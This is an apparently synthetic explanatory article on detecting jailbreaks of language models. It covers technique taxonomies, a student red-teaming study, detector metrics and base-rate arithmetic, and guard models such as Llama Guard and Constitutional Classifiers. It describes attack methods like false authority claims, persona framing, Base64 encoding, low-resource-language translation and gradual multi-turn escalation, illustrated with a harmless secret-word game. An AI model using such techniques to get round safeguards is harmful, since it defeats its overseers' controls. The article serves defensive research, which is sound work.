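# Detecting jailbreaks with a taxonomy of attack techniques, across languages and multi-turn conversations

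## Jailbreaks, detectors and how detection is measured

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make a large language model produce what its safety rules forbid. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to continue text from a vast body of writing, and their developers then train them to follow instructions but refuse some. Some ways of asking get past these refusals, so developers add detectors. A detector is any component that decides whether an input, output or conversation is a jailbreak attempt or is unsafe. A guard model is a detector that is itself a language model or classifier, trained for the job and run beside the main model.

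In a harmless example, a developer gives a model the word "marmalade" and tells it, in the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user's message), never to reveal the word. A user asks for the word and the model refuses, so the user claims to be the developer or proposes a story in which a character reveals it. Both are jailbreak attempts, and an attempt succeeds if the user learns the word.

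Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, describe an online game run by the security company Lakera in which players try to make a model reveal a password. They released 279,000 attacks that players wrote for it. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) pits automated attackers against automated defenders in the same game, with one message and one reply before the attacker must guess. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, set students at Sapienza University of Rome nine attack tasks, one of which was to make a model reveal a hidden word. The game appeals to researchers partly because success depends only on whether the player gets the password, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful.

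Pfister and colleagues divide an attack into a payload, which is what the attacker wants the model to do, and a trigger, which is whatever helps persuade it. In the marmalade example, the payload is "reveal the word" and the trigger is the false claim of authority or the story. There are taxonomies of both. A harm taxonomy is a structured list of forbidden content, such as weapons or privacy violations. A technique taxonomy is a structured list of the ways attackers steer a model, and Giarrusso and colleagues sort theirs into seven families, from impersonation to data poisoning. A detector that works from a list of dangerous subjects could miss the marmalade attack, because no harm taxonomy includes marmalade.

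### Why safety training gives way

*Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), gives the most widely used account of why jailbreaks work. It proposes two causes, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. For example, training rewards a model for writing the story a user asks for. If the story requires a word the model was told to keep secret, being helpful conflicts with keeping the secret, and the model sometimes reveals the word. To test the idea, Wei and his co-authors gave GPT-4 a set of 32 harmful requests, along with rules for the form of the answer that prohibited the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with a quarter of the requests. It complied with none when they inverted the rules, so the effect came from the content of the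 rules and not the mere presence of extra instructions.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding and complied with about a third of the harmful requests when they were encoded, compared with 3% when they were in plain English. The older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable to this attack because it mostly could not read the encoded requests.

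The argument about encodings also applies to languages. A model learns to read many languages from its general training, but its examples of refusal are overwhelmingly in a few. If a language is present in the general training but rare in the refusal examples, the model should understand a forbidden request in that language and answer it. Wei and colleagues list translation among the ways of disguising a prompt, and they took the success of Base64 as a reason for caution about claims that safety training transfers between languages. If the model hardly knows the language, however, it will fail to understand the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with Base64. The problem should be worst in languages that a model reads fairly well but that its safety training barely covered, and the number of such languages grows as models improve.

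The same reasoning applies to detectors, because a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their warning applies to a small guard model trained on English that screens messages for a large model that reads a hundred languages.

This is still a hypothesis. The researchers who proposed it had no access to the training data of the models they attacked and said they could confirm it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hypothesis prominent but adds that why safeguards fail is still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claimed support for the second cause from attacks that combine techniques that a model resists individually. This fits the theory,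 but combining techniques may also increase the competition between objectives, so the result does not clearly separate the two causes.

### Where a detector sits and how much it sees

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of guardrails whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security, sorts detectors by when they act. Some read the user's message before the main model does. In the marmalade game, such a detector would look for false claims of authority or any interest in the secret. Blocking a message at this stage avoids running the main model, but the detector must work without seeing the reply. Others monitor the main model's internal activity while it processes the message, which requires access that outsiders to a commercial model do not have. Output detectors read the finished reply, which adds some delay. A crude check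 for the secret word would stop a reply that contains "marmalade" but miss one that describes a bitter orange preserve. Llama Guard, an early guard model that assigns unsafe text to a harm category, can read the prompt and the reply together.

How much a detector sees at once is a separate matter from where it sits, and the name for it is observation scope. The unit is the turn, one user message together with the model's reply. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the same type devoted to multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguish three scopes:

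- At turn level, the detector inspects only the current message, reply or immediate context.
- At session level, it inspects the full history of one conversation.
- At cross-session level, it links several conversations and analyses them jointly.

Suppose the user never asks for the word itself, but asks how many letters it has, then whether it is edible, then whether it goes on toast. This is a multi-turn attack, a jailbreak whose intent is spread over several turns. A turn-level detector checks each question separately, and each looks harmless on its own. A session-level detector checks the whole conversation, so it has enough context to recognize a guessing game. If three people each ask one question from separate accounts and later combine the answers, only a detector that links the accounts can find the attack. A wider scope gives a detector more chance of recognizing an attack but doesn't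 guarantee that it will, and it requires storing and reading more of what honest users write.

Li and colleagues also distinguish the monitor that a company runs on live traffic from the judge that researchers use afterwards to decide whether an attack worked. A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a monitor would do, because the judge is given the attacker's goal and the monitor has to infer it.

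### Counting hits and false alarms

Most results on detectors are based on four ratios. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs or conversations that are real attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output.

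Attack success rate describes the whole system because, as Wang and colleagues explain, an attack succeeds only if the detector lets it through and the main model then complies. The rate can therefore be low even when the detector misses nearly every attack, if the main model refuses most of them. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In the tests in *Jailbroken*, the best single attack obtained answers to 94% of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and 84% from Claude v1.3, but an attacker who could pick among 28 attacks for each request reached 100% on both. Outside password games, someone also has to decide what counts as success. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that 3 of them met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

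Precision behaves less intuitively than the rest, because it depends on how rare attacks are. Imagine a service with 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks. A detector with a recall of 80% flags 800 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1% it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. It raises 10,790 alarms in all, and about 7% of them are right. In general, for recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b* (the share of conversations that are attacks),

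$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, and improving recall does little for precision. Cutting false alarms does a great deal:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 80%, false-positive rate 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Recall 100%, false-positive rate 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
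| Recall 80%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that field still unclear about how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) applies the argument to jailbreak detection by measuring recall at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%.

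Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter. Giarrusso and colleagues put recall first because a missed attack lets a malicious request through, while a false alarm only blocks a harmless prompt. At the base rate above, however, about twelve harmless conversations are flagged for every attack caught. Pfister and colleagues treat the harm to honest users as half of the problem, and they count a user's session as bad if it contains even one block. By that measure, false alarms add up quickly for a detector that judges each message separately. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations will contain at least one block. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what an alarm triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through the same arithmetic for fraud defences,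 points out that a confirming phone call before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can.

A published false-positive rate also may not hold for prompts from real users. Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Tehabsim and colleagues took a detector that reads a model's internal activity and set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four main models the detector was reading. With Llama-2 as the main model, the detector caught 96.5% of attacks at that threshold, averaged over twelve kinds. When they reset the threshold to keep false alarms on real prompts near 5%, the average fell to 57%. For attacks translated into Zulu, the detection rate fell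 to 3.4%, although with Llama-3 the same detector caught 75% of them.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the detectors of this type that they tested had an average recall above 41.6%, well below the 80% in the worked example. *JailbreaksOverTime* reports a recall above 95% at the same false-positive rate for a guard model fine-tuned on a month of labelled prompts. The most likely reason for the difference is that this guard model was trained on traffic similar to the traffic it was tested on. A recall figure is of little use to a defender without the false-positive rate and the source of the harmless prompts used to measure that rate.

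### English prompts, one at a time

Researchers built and tested most early detectors on single prompts in English. The simplest explanation is that this was the data they had. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only and ten were in Chinese only. Sixteen covered English and other languages, and the broadest of those reached 106 languages by machine translation from English. The most common format was the chat-style question or instruction, and very few datasets recorded people using a model naturally. The reviewers started with a list they circulated on Twitter and Reddit, and included only datasets on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. They may have missed some work published elsewhere, but that is unlikely to explain such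 a large gap between English and other languages.

Reusing older data helped keep datasets in English and limited to single prompts. More than half of the 2024 datasets in that review drew wholly or partly on older ones, and reused English prompts produce more English datasets. Research also focused on single prompts. Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak as one modified prompt, did not let the attacker alter the message history, and left attacks over several rounds as an open problem. Two years later, Wang and colleagues still found that research on single-turn attacks was mature and studies of multi-turn attacks were scarce. Single prompts are also much easier to label. An annotator reads one text and gives one verdict, whereas labeling a conversation can also require deciding where the attack began, and a conversation in Italian or Zulu needs an annotator who reads the language.

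The imbalance towards English has persisted since the early period. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review that included only papers written in English, found that English dominates benchmarks, training methods and attack studies. (Low-resource languages have little text available for training models.) *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the slow development of multilingual safety to a strong reliance on English-centric data.

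One proposal for improving detection is to label the attack technique, since a false claim of authority looks much the same whether the user wants a secret word or instructions for making a weapon. Another is to judge the content alone, since a forbidden answer is forbidden however the user obtained it. The third is to read the whole conversation, because the answers to three innocent questions about something people put on toast can together reveal the secret word.

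## The case for labelling the attacker's technique

The main argument for technique labels is that they can apply earlier in an attack than harm labels. In a gradual attack, nothing the user writes fits a harm label until late in the conversation. The user has to start steering the model before then, and a technique label names how they do it. In the final version of their paper, published in July 2026, Giarrusso and colleagues apply this argument to existing guardrails, many of which work from lists of risks. They argue that harm labels give a detector little help with the intermediate steps that make a multi-turn attack work.

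Suppose an attacker asks a model to speak as a character with no rules, chats with the character for a while, and only then raises a dangerous subject. A detector that recognized the persona at the start could apply a stricter threshold from then on, even though there was no dangerous subject to classify yet.

Harm labels clearly come late for a detector that reads one turn at a time. Whether technique labels come early depends on the technique. An encoded message or a false claim to be the developer stands out immediately, but a request for a story doesn't, because honest users ask for stories all the time. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a developer can make a system more resistant to attack by training it to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. A detector trained on technique labels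 alone could easily learn the same shortcut.

Technique labels also help developers decide what to repair. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) point out that very different attacks can end in the same harm. If a test shows only that a model gave out private data, the developer can't tell whether the weakness is in how the model handles encoded text or how it responds to role play. Sorting the results by technique would narrow down the cause.

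Shvets (2026) uses technique labels to look for gaps in testing. The paper's taxonomy lists 507 kinds of attack, of which 401 come from a collection of 932 security papers and the rest from a threat model. Shvets then makes a grid of six groups of techniques and four kinds of target. The three main benchmarks in the study cover at most a quarter of the 24 cells, and no two cover the same cell.

A detector could record the attacker's technique alongside the harm label. In the version 1.0 report, Maple and colleagues treat hazards and attacks as independent dimensions, because an attacker can use one technique for many harmful aims or try many techniques for the same aim.

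### Seven families of technique

Several groups had sorted jailbreaks by technique before the Sapienza study. As Giarrusso and colleagues recount, Yi Liu and colleagues proposed ten techniques in three families, and Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues found ten patterns in five categories by studying real users' strategies. Abhinav Rao and colleagues linked techniques to the attacker's intent. These schemes overlapped and often used different names for the same thing. For example, Rao called disguising the spelling of a request an "orthographic technique", while Liu called it "character-level encoding". The Sapienza researchers, who do not claim to have found new attacks, merged the existing lists, recorded which old category corresponds to which new one, and adjusted the result to fit the attacks they collected.

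The taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues has three levels. Its seven families divide into techniques, and some techniques divide into variants. Their project page gives a total of 50 techniques.

Impersonation and fictional scenarios give the model a role or a setting in which the forbidden answer seems to belong. An example from the marmalade game is the story whose character reveals the word. The family also includes requests presented as research, jokes or games. Privilege escalation relies on a false claim about who the user is or what state the model is in, such as that the user is an administrator or that the model's restrictions no longer apply. Giarrusso and colleagues also count writing in capital letters as privilege escalation, because it imitates the look of a command.

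Persuasion uses pressure that works on people. Yi Zeng and colleagues had catalogued forty persuasion techniques, which the Sapienza researchers reduced to six groups covering appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency, repetition, and threats. They argue that persuasion works on models because training on human conversation also teaches them patterns of social influence. Cognitive overload draws the model's processing away from its safety rules. An attacker may bury a request in a very long text, mix it with distracting tasks, or break it into pieces for the model to reassemble.

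Encoding and obfuscation change how a request is written, using misspelling, paraphrase, unusual alphabets or codes such as Base64, so that it no longer resembles the examples the model learned to refuse. Goal-conflicting attacks give the model instructions that compete with its safety rules, for example by forbidding it to refuse. These two families correspond respectively to mismatched generalization and competing objectives, the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed.

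The last family is data poisoning, which in this taxonomy means planting misleading material in the conversation. The term usually refers to tampering with a model's training data. The planted material may be a false premise, a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, or a sequence of requests that starts innocently and becomes steadily more harmful, which the researchers call incremental poisoning.

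Attack techniques can overlap. A user who claims to be the developer is escalating privileges, while one who claims that experts approve of the request is using persuasion, and a single sentence can do both. Giarrusso and colleagues note that hiding instructions inside a file or a piece of code often combines obfuscation with cognitive overload. They used multi-label annotation so that one conversation could carry several technique labels. They also kept a separate label, automatic attacks, for conversations that relied mainly on trigger phrases found by computer search. That label describes how someone produced the attack rather than how the attack influences the model.

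The taxonomy lists low-resource language as a variant in the encoding family and incremental poisoning as a technique in the data-poisoning family. Both are also conditions under which any other technique can occur. For example, a user can claim in Zulu to be the developer, or develop a story over eight turns.

The double role makes detection harder. A false claim of authority is suspicious in any language, but a message in Zulu usually just means that the user speaks Zulu. A detector that learned to treat a low-resource language as a sign of attack would flag honest speakers of that language. Incremental poisoning has a milder version of this problem, since honest conversations also tend to move from general questions to specific ones. The double role also makes techniques harder to compare. Counting how often each label occurs doesn't show whether a detector still works in another language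 or over more turns. To find that out, a researcher has to keep the technique the same and change only the language or only the number of turns.

### The Sapienza experiment

To collect attacks, Giarrusso and colleagues recruited 48 students from a master's course on AI and robotics and gave each a two-hour session. The target was Minerva-7B-instruct, a model with seven billion parameters that a Sapienza group trained on Italian and English text. The students worked on nine tasks in three areas:

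- Attacks on data meant making the model express gender bias, express ethnic bias or violate someone's privacy.
- Attacks on the model meant obtaining information that could cause physical harm, obtaining information that could cause other harm, or making the model state falsehoods as fact.
- Attacks on infrastructure meant breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, revealing a hidden word or extracting part of the system prompt itself.

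For the infrastructure tasks, the researchers added the relevant prohibitions to the system prompt. Students wrote most of their attacks in Italian and a small share in English. They produced 1,364 conversations with about three user prompts each, and the attack succeeded in 185 of the conversations (13.6%). The researchers then labelled every conversation by hand with the techniques it contained.

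Data of this kind was scarce. Giarrusso and colleagues found two earlier datasets with Italian jailbreaks, both made up of single prompts with harm labels. They also found two public multi-turn datasets with technique labels, SafeDialBench and Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, each with seven techniques.

The table gives the results by family. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts, assuming the conversations are independent.

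| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks (separate label) | 51 | 12 | 23.5% | 14–37% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% | 13–23% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% | 13–18% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 11–19% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% | 10–18% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% | 10–15% |
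| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 6–19% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | 6–15% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 3–13% |

The data in this table don't support ranking the techniques by how dangerous they are, partly because the rows overlap. The seven families together have 2,296 entries, far more than the number of conversations. If the automatic and no-technique labels never overlap with the families, the remaining 1,203 conversations involve an average of 1.9 families each. A successful attack that combined a story with an appeal to urgency counts once under fiction and once under persuasion, even if the urgency contributed nothing. The 15.1% for impersonation is therefore the success rate of conversations that included impersonation, not the effect of impersonation itself.

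Successful conversations also involved an average of 1.9 families. These data therefore give no sign that using more families at once made an attack more likely to work, although particular combinations may have helped.

The small counts are another obstacle. The intervals for all seven families overlap. The gap between data poisoning and obfuscation is about two standard errors, which would be moderately strong evidence for a comparison chosen in advance but is weaker here because these are the highest and lowest of the seven families. The intervals are also too narrow, because 48 students produced all the conversations, an average of 28 each, and a student who found an approach that worked could use it again. Giarrusso and colleagues give slightly different totals on their project page, with 1,398 conversations and 195 successes. In those figures, persuasion is ahead of data poisoning,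 by 17.1% to 16.9%, but automatic attacks are still at the top and obfuscation is still the lowest of the seven families.

Giarrusso and colleagues report that the task of breaking an arbitrary rule had a success rate of 48%, far above the average. A family of techniques that students often used on that task would therefore look effective in the table even if it did not help.

The data-poisoning family's lead comes entirely from conversations in which students used incremental poisoning, a gradual escalation, and no other technique. Students succeeded in 12 of these 36 conversations. In the family's other 162 conversations they succeeded 22 times, or 13.6%, which is exactly the average for the whole dataset. This fits the view that gradual attacks deserve special attention. But the counts for individual techniques are even smaller than those for families, and the interval around 12 out of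 36 runs from about 20% to 50%. Some of the effect could also come from easy tasks or from the extra attempts that a longer conversation allows.

A family average can also hide an effective technique. Goal conflict has a below-average success rate of 11.9%, but one technique within it, which makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose, succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations that included it. A defender who gave goal conflict low priority because of its average would overlook this technique.

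Finally, every number comes from one small model, Minerva. The low rate for obfuscation is probably the result least likely to hold for other models. Minerva may have resisted disguised requests because it could not read them, as was the case for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Base64. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable.

The comparison between using some technique and using none is more reliable. Under the same assumption about overlaps, attempts succeeded in 13.8% of conversations that used at least one of the seven families, compared with 6.4% of those that used direct requests. The difference is a little over two standard errors and agrees with much other research on jailbreaks. But here too the students chose when to use a technique, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

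The experiment does not test the argument about timing. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled whole conversations, so the labels do not show at which turn a technique became visible. The conversations also had only about three prompts each, which left little room for an early warning. The dataset, like their detection test with GPT-5, contained only attacks, so it cannot show how often the same techniques appear in honest use.

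### One label or several

In February 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems, released its own technique taxonomy as version 0.7 of its jailbreak methodology. The taxonomy covers single-prompt attacks, and each attack belongs to exactly one lowest-level category, called a leaf. Maple and colleagues adopted it unchanged for version 1.0 and count four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves.

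In the version 0.7 paper, Maple and colleagues define the four families by what the attacker does to the prompt. Perturbation changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or a structured format. Overt carriers openly tell the model to set its rules aside, or assign it a persona that has no rules. Composition and ordering rely on how the parts of a prompt fit together, for example when a harmless scenario surrounds a harmful request. Persuasion, one of the seven Sapienza families, is not a separate family in this taxonomy.

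To build the taxonomy, the group searched for attacks published between 2015 and 2025, drafted a tree of categories and tried to assign each attack to one leaf according to its dominant mechanism. When an attack fitted two leaves, they first clarified the definitions, and split or merged categories only if that failed. After each change, they reclassified every attack. They planned to stop when every attack had exactly one leaf and the tree no longer changed.

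This procedure makes the attacks look tidier than they are. Each attack has a single place in the taxonomy partly because the taxonomy excludes the awkward cases. It postpones to a later version any prompts that mix techniques so thoroughly that none dominates. It also excludes attacks in languages other than English, and multi-turn attacks, partly because the state of the conversation and the attacker's ability to adapt make multi-turn attacks hard to label.

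There are still good reasons to give each prompt only one label. Maple and colleagues want different organizations to label the same prompt the same way, and they want success rates to stay comparable between releases. A prompt placed in several categories counts several times, which can make a test set seem to cover more techniques than it does. Single labels also make balanced sampling easier, because a benchmark designer who knows which leaf of the taxonomy each attack belongs to can draw equally from every leaf. Maple and colleagues warn that well-known styles such as role play dominate informal collections of attacks. In the Sapienza dataset, for example, impersonation and fiction appear in 51% of conversations.

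The two projects also obtain their labels differently. In the MLCommons procedure, testers apply a chosen transformation to a plain harmful request, so they know the main technique in advance. The Sapienza researchers had to identify the techniques afterwards from what the students had written. Using one label per attack makes sense for a test set built to order, but it doesn't suit improvised conversations well.

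Suppose a user playing the secret-word game improvises four messages in a row. The table shows how each rule applies to that conversation. The MLCommons rule covers only single prompts, so the last column shows the result for each message separately.

| Turn | What the user does | Sapienza labels (several allowed) | MLCommons family (one only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims to be the developer and asks for the word | Privilege escalation | Overt carriers |
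| 2 | Proposes a story about a cook who guards a secret word | Fictional framing | None, because the message asks for nothing forbidden |
| 3 | Asks what the cook spreads on her toast | Fictional framing, incremental poisoning | None, for the same reason |
| 4 | Says the story is due in five minutes and asks the cook to say the word | Fictional framing, urgency, incremental poisoning | Overt carriers or composition and ordering |

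At turn 4, an annotator following the MLCommons rule has to decide whether the cook is a persona, which points to overt carriers, or part of a scenario built around the request, which points to composition and ordering. Good definitions can settle this, and two annotators who follow them should then agree, but either label leaves out the appeal to urgency. A single label for the whole conversation would probably be fiction, which would also leave out the false claim of authority in the first message, the clearest warning in the conversation.

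Under the Sapienza rule, the conversation keeps all four labels. If the user learns the word, the success counts for four different families, and the totals don't show which of them mattered. Separating their effects would take many conversations with each combination of techniques. Seven families allow 127 combinations, so the 1,364 Sapienza conversations would give only about 11 for each, even if they were spread evenly. Annotators also have more chances to disagree, since they must decide how many labels to apply as well as which ones. Giarrusso and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed.

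Maple and colleagues compare earlier taxonomies against six requirements for a benchmark, and find that one by Sorokoletova and colleagues, apparently the Sapienza taxonomy, meets three. Their own taxonomy meets all six, as expected given that they wrote the requirements. One requirement is that each attack belongs to a single leaf of the taxonomy, so a scheme that allows several labels per conversation fails it by design. This failure matters much less for a detector than for a benchmark. A detector that correctly identifies urgency at turn 4 should not be penalised because an annotator decided that fiction was the dominant technique.

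As a compromise, annotators could mark every technique in a conversation, note the turn where each first appears, and name one as dominant. Researchers could then calculate success rates under either rule, whereas they can't recover several labels from a dataset with only one per conversation. This would take considerable extra work, but the turn numbers would let researchers directly test the claim that techniques become visible before harm does.

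In the example, that is true of the false claim of authority but not of the gradual part of the attack. The request for a story at turn 2 looks like thousands of honest ones. An annotator can apply the incremental-poisoning label only from turn 3, and only by comparing the question about toast with the messages before it. A detector that reads each message separately could not apply that label, however good its list of techniques.

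## The case for judging harmful content

In the toast conversation, a detector that judges content would ignore the cook, the deadline and the false claim to be the developer, and check only whether the model reveals the word. People who favour this approach argue that the purpose of detection is to prevent harm. Coaxing a model into playing a lawless character hurts nobody if it produces only bad dialogue. Usable instructions for a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether the user got them through a story, a false credential or an encoded message. A detector that recognizes the instructions therefore covers every technique, including ones not yet invented, and need not flag novelists for writing about villains.

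Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes this position about its own models. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek, a cybersecurity news site, that a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack, and that getting the model to keep talking after it had refused did not count.

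Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks follows the same logic. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. If the first score is zero, the rating stops there, however ingenious the technique. One example in the draft is a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

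By this standard, the marmalade attack is hardly a jailbreak. Anthropic treats attempts to extract Claude's system prompt as out of scope, while the Sapienza researchers counted such attempts as attacks. Both positions make sense, because Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts itself, but a leak would hurt a company that keeps confidential pricing rules in its system prompt. To judge by harm, someone has to write down what counts as harm, and the answer differs between services.

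### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, turned such a written list into a working detector. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from their employer Meta, in its smallest version of seven billion parameters. The model is old now, but its design is still the easiest to follow step by step. Each time Llama Guard runs, it receives a text with four parts:

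- The policy is a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each. The default list covers violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning.
- The task tells Llama Guard whether to judge the user's messages or the main model's replies.
- The conversation can have one turn or several.
- The output format asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the content is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

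In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message is safe, but the reply is unsafe and falls under the category of criminal planning. A detector that gave one verdict for the whole exchange would have to either flag the user's safe message along with the reply or miss the unsafe reply.

Before Llama Guard writes its first word, it calculates a probability for every word it could write, and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. At a score of 0.3, Llama Guard would normally write "safe", but an operator who worries more about missed attacks could block everything that scores above 0.2. To get a score for one category, the operator removes all the others from the policy and runs the detector again.

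This works only if the model follows the list it is given. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 prompts and replies labeled by Meta's in-house testers, and altered many of the training examples. In some copies they deleted categories from the list that the example did not violate. In others they deleted all the categories it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The model therefore learned to label advice on stealing a tiger unsafe only when the policy prohibits help with crime. An operator can then replace the policy by editing text, without retraining the model.

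To test this, Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under a different policy. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 when its prompt also included descriptions and a few examples of each category. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856. Replacing the policy helped, but Llama Guard already scored nearly as well with its own categories, probably because the two lists overlap a good deal.

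Llama Guard scored about 0.95 on its own test data but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. Precision would probably be lower still on live traffic, where attacks are rarer. The training data was also entirely in English, and although Llama Guard accepts whole conversations, Inan and colleagues trained it on only the opening messages.

### Reasoning from a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a more recent version of the same idea. The model, which anyone can download in two sizes, takes a policy and some content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A conventional classifier instead infers the rules from thousands of examples that people labelled under the policy, so changing the rules requires new labels and new training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can read the reasoning, find the sentence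 in the policy that caused a mistake, and rewrite it.

The policy in this design doesn't have to be about harm. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use this kind of classifier to find posts about cheating. A developer could also write a policy that prohibits any hint about the word "marmalade", or paste in a technique taxonomy and ask which techniques a message uses. Policy-based classification is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument about labels.

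The published results are modest. The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the release. The larger model's F1 score was 82.9% on the moderation data that Inan and colleagues used and 79.3% on ToxicChat. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high, but it doesn't show the balance between them. An F1 score of 82.9% could come from 75% precision and 93% recall, or from the reverse, and the first detector would raise more false alarms while the second would miss more harmful content.

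OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find messages on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

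### Putting the policy into the training data

Anthropic puts its policy into the classifier's training instead of its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is permitted and what is not. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote large numbers of requests and replies for each category, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. To change the policy, they edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain, which takes longer than editing a prompt but avoids labelling everything by hand.

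One classifier checked the user's input. Another checked the main model's output and updated its score with every token (the short unit of text a model writes at each step), so it could stop a reply partway through. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One appeared to do so only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output.

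The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts held out of training. The guarded system refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. Assuming the main model's own refusals stayed the same, the classifiers stopped about 94% of the attempts it would have answered. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, while the small rise in refusals was measured on the later version.

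The training method also weakens the claim that a harm-based detector can ignore technique. Sharma and colleagues rewrote their examples using known jailbreak techniques and translation, and had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model or otherwise disguise the model's output, so the classifier partly learned to detect technique.

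### Encoded requests and hidden answers

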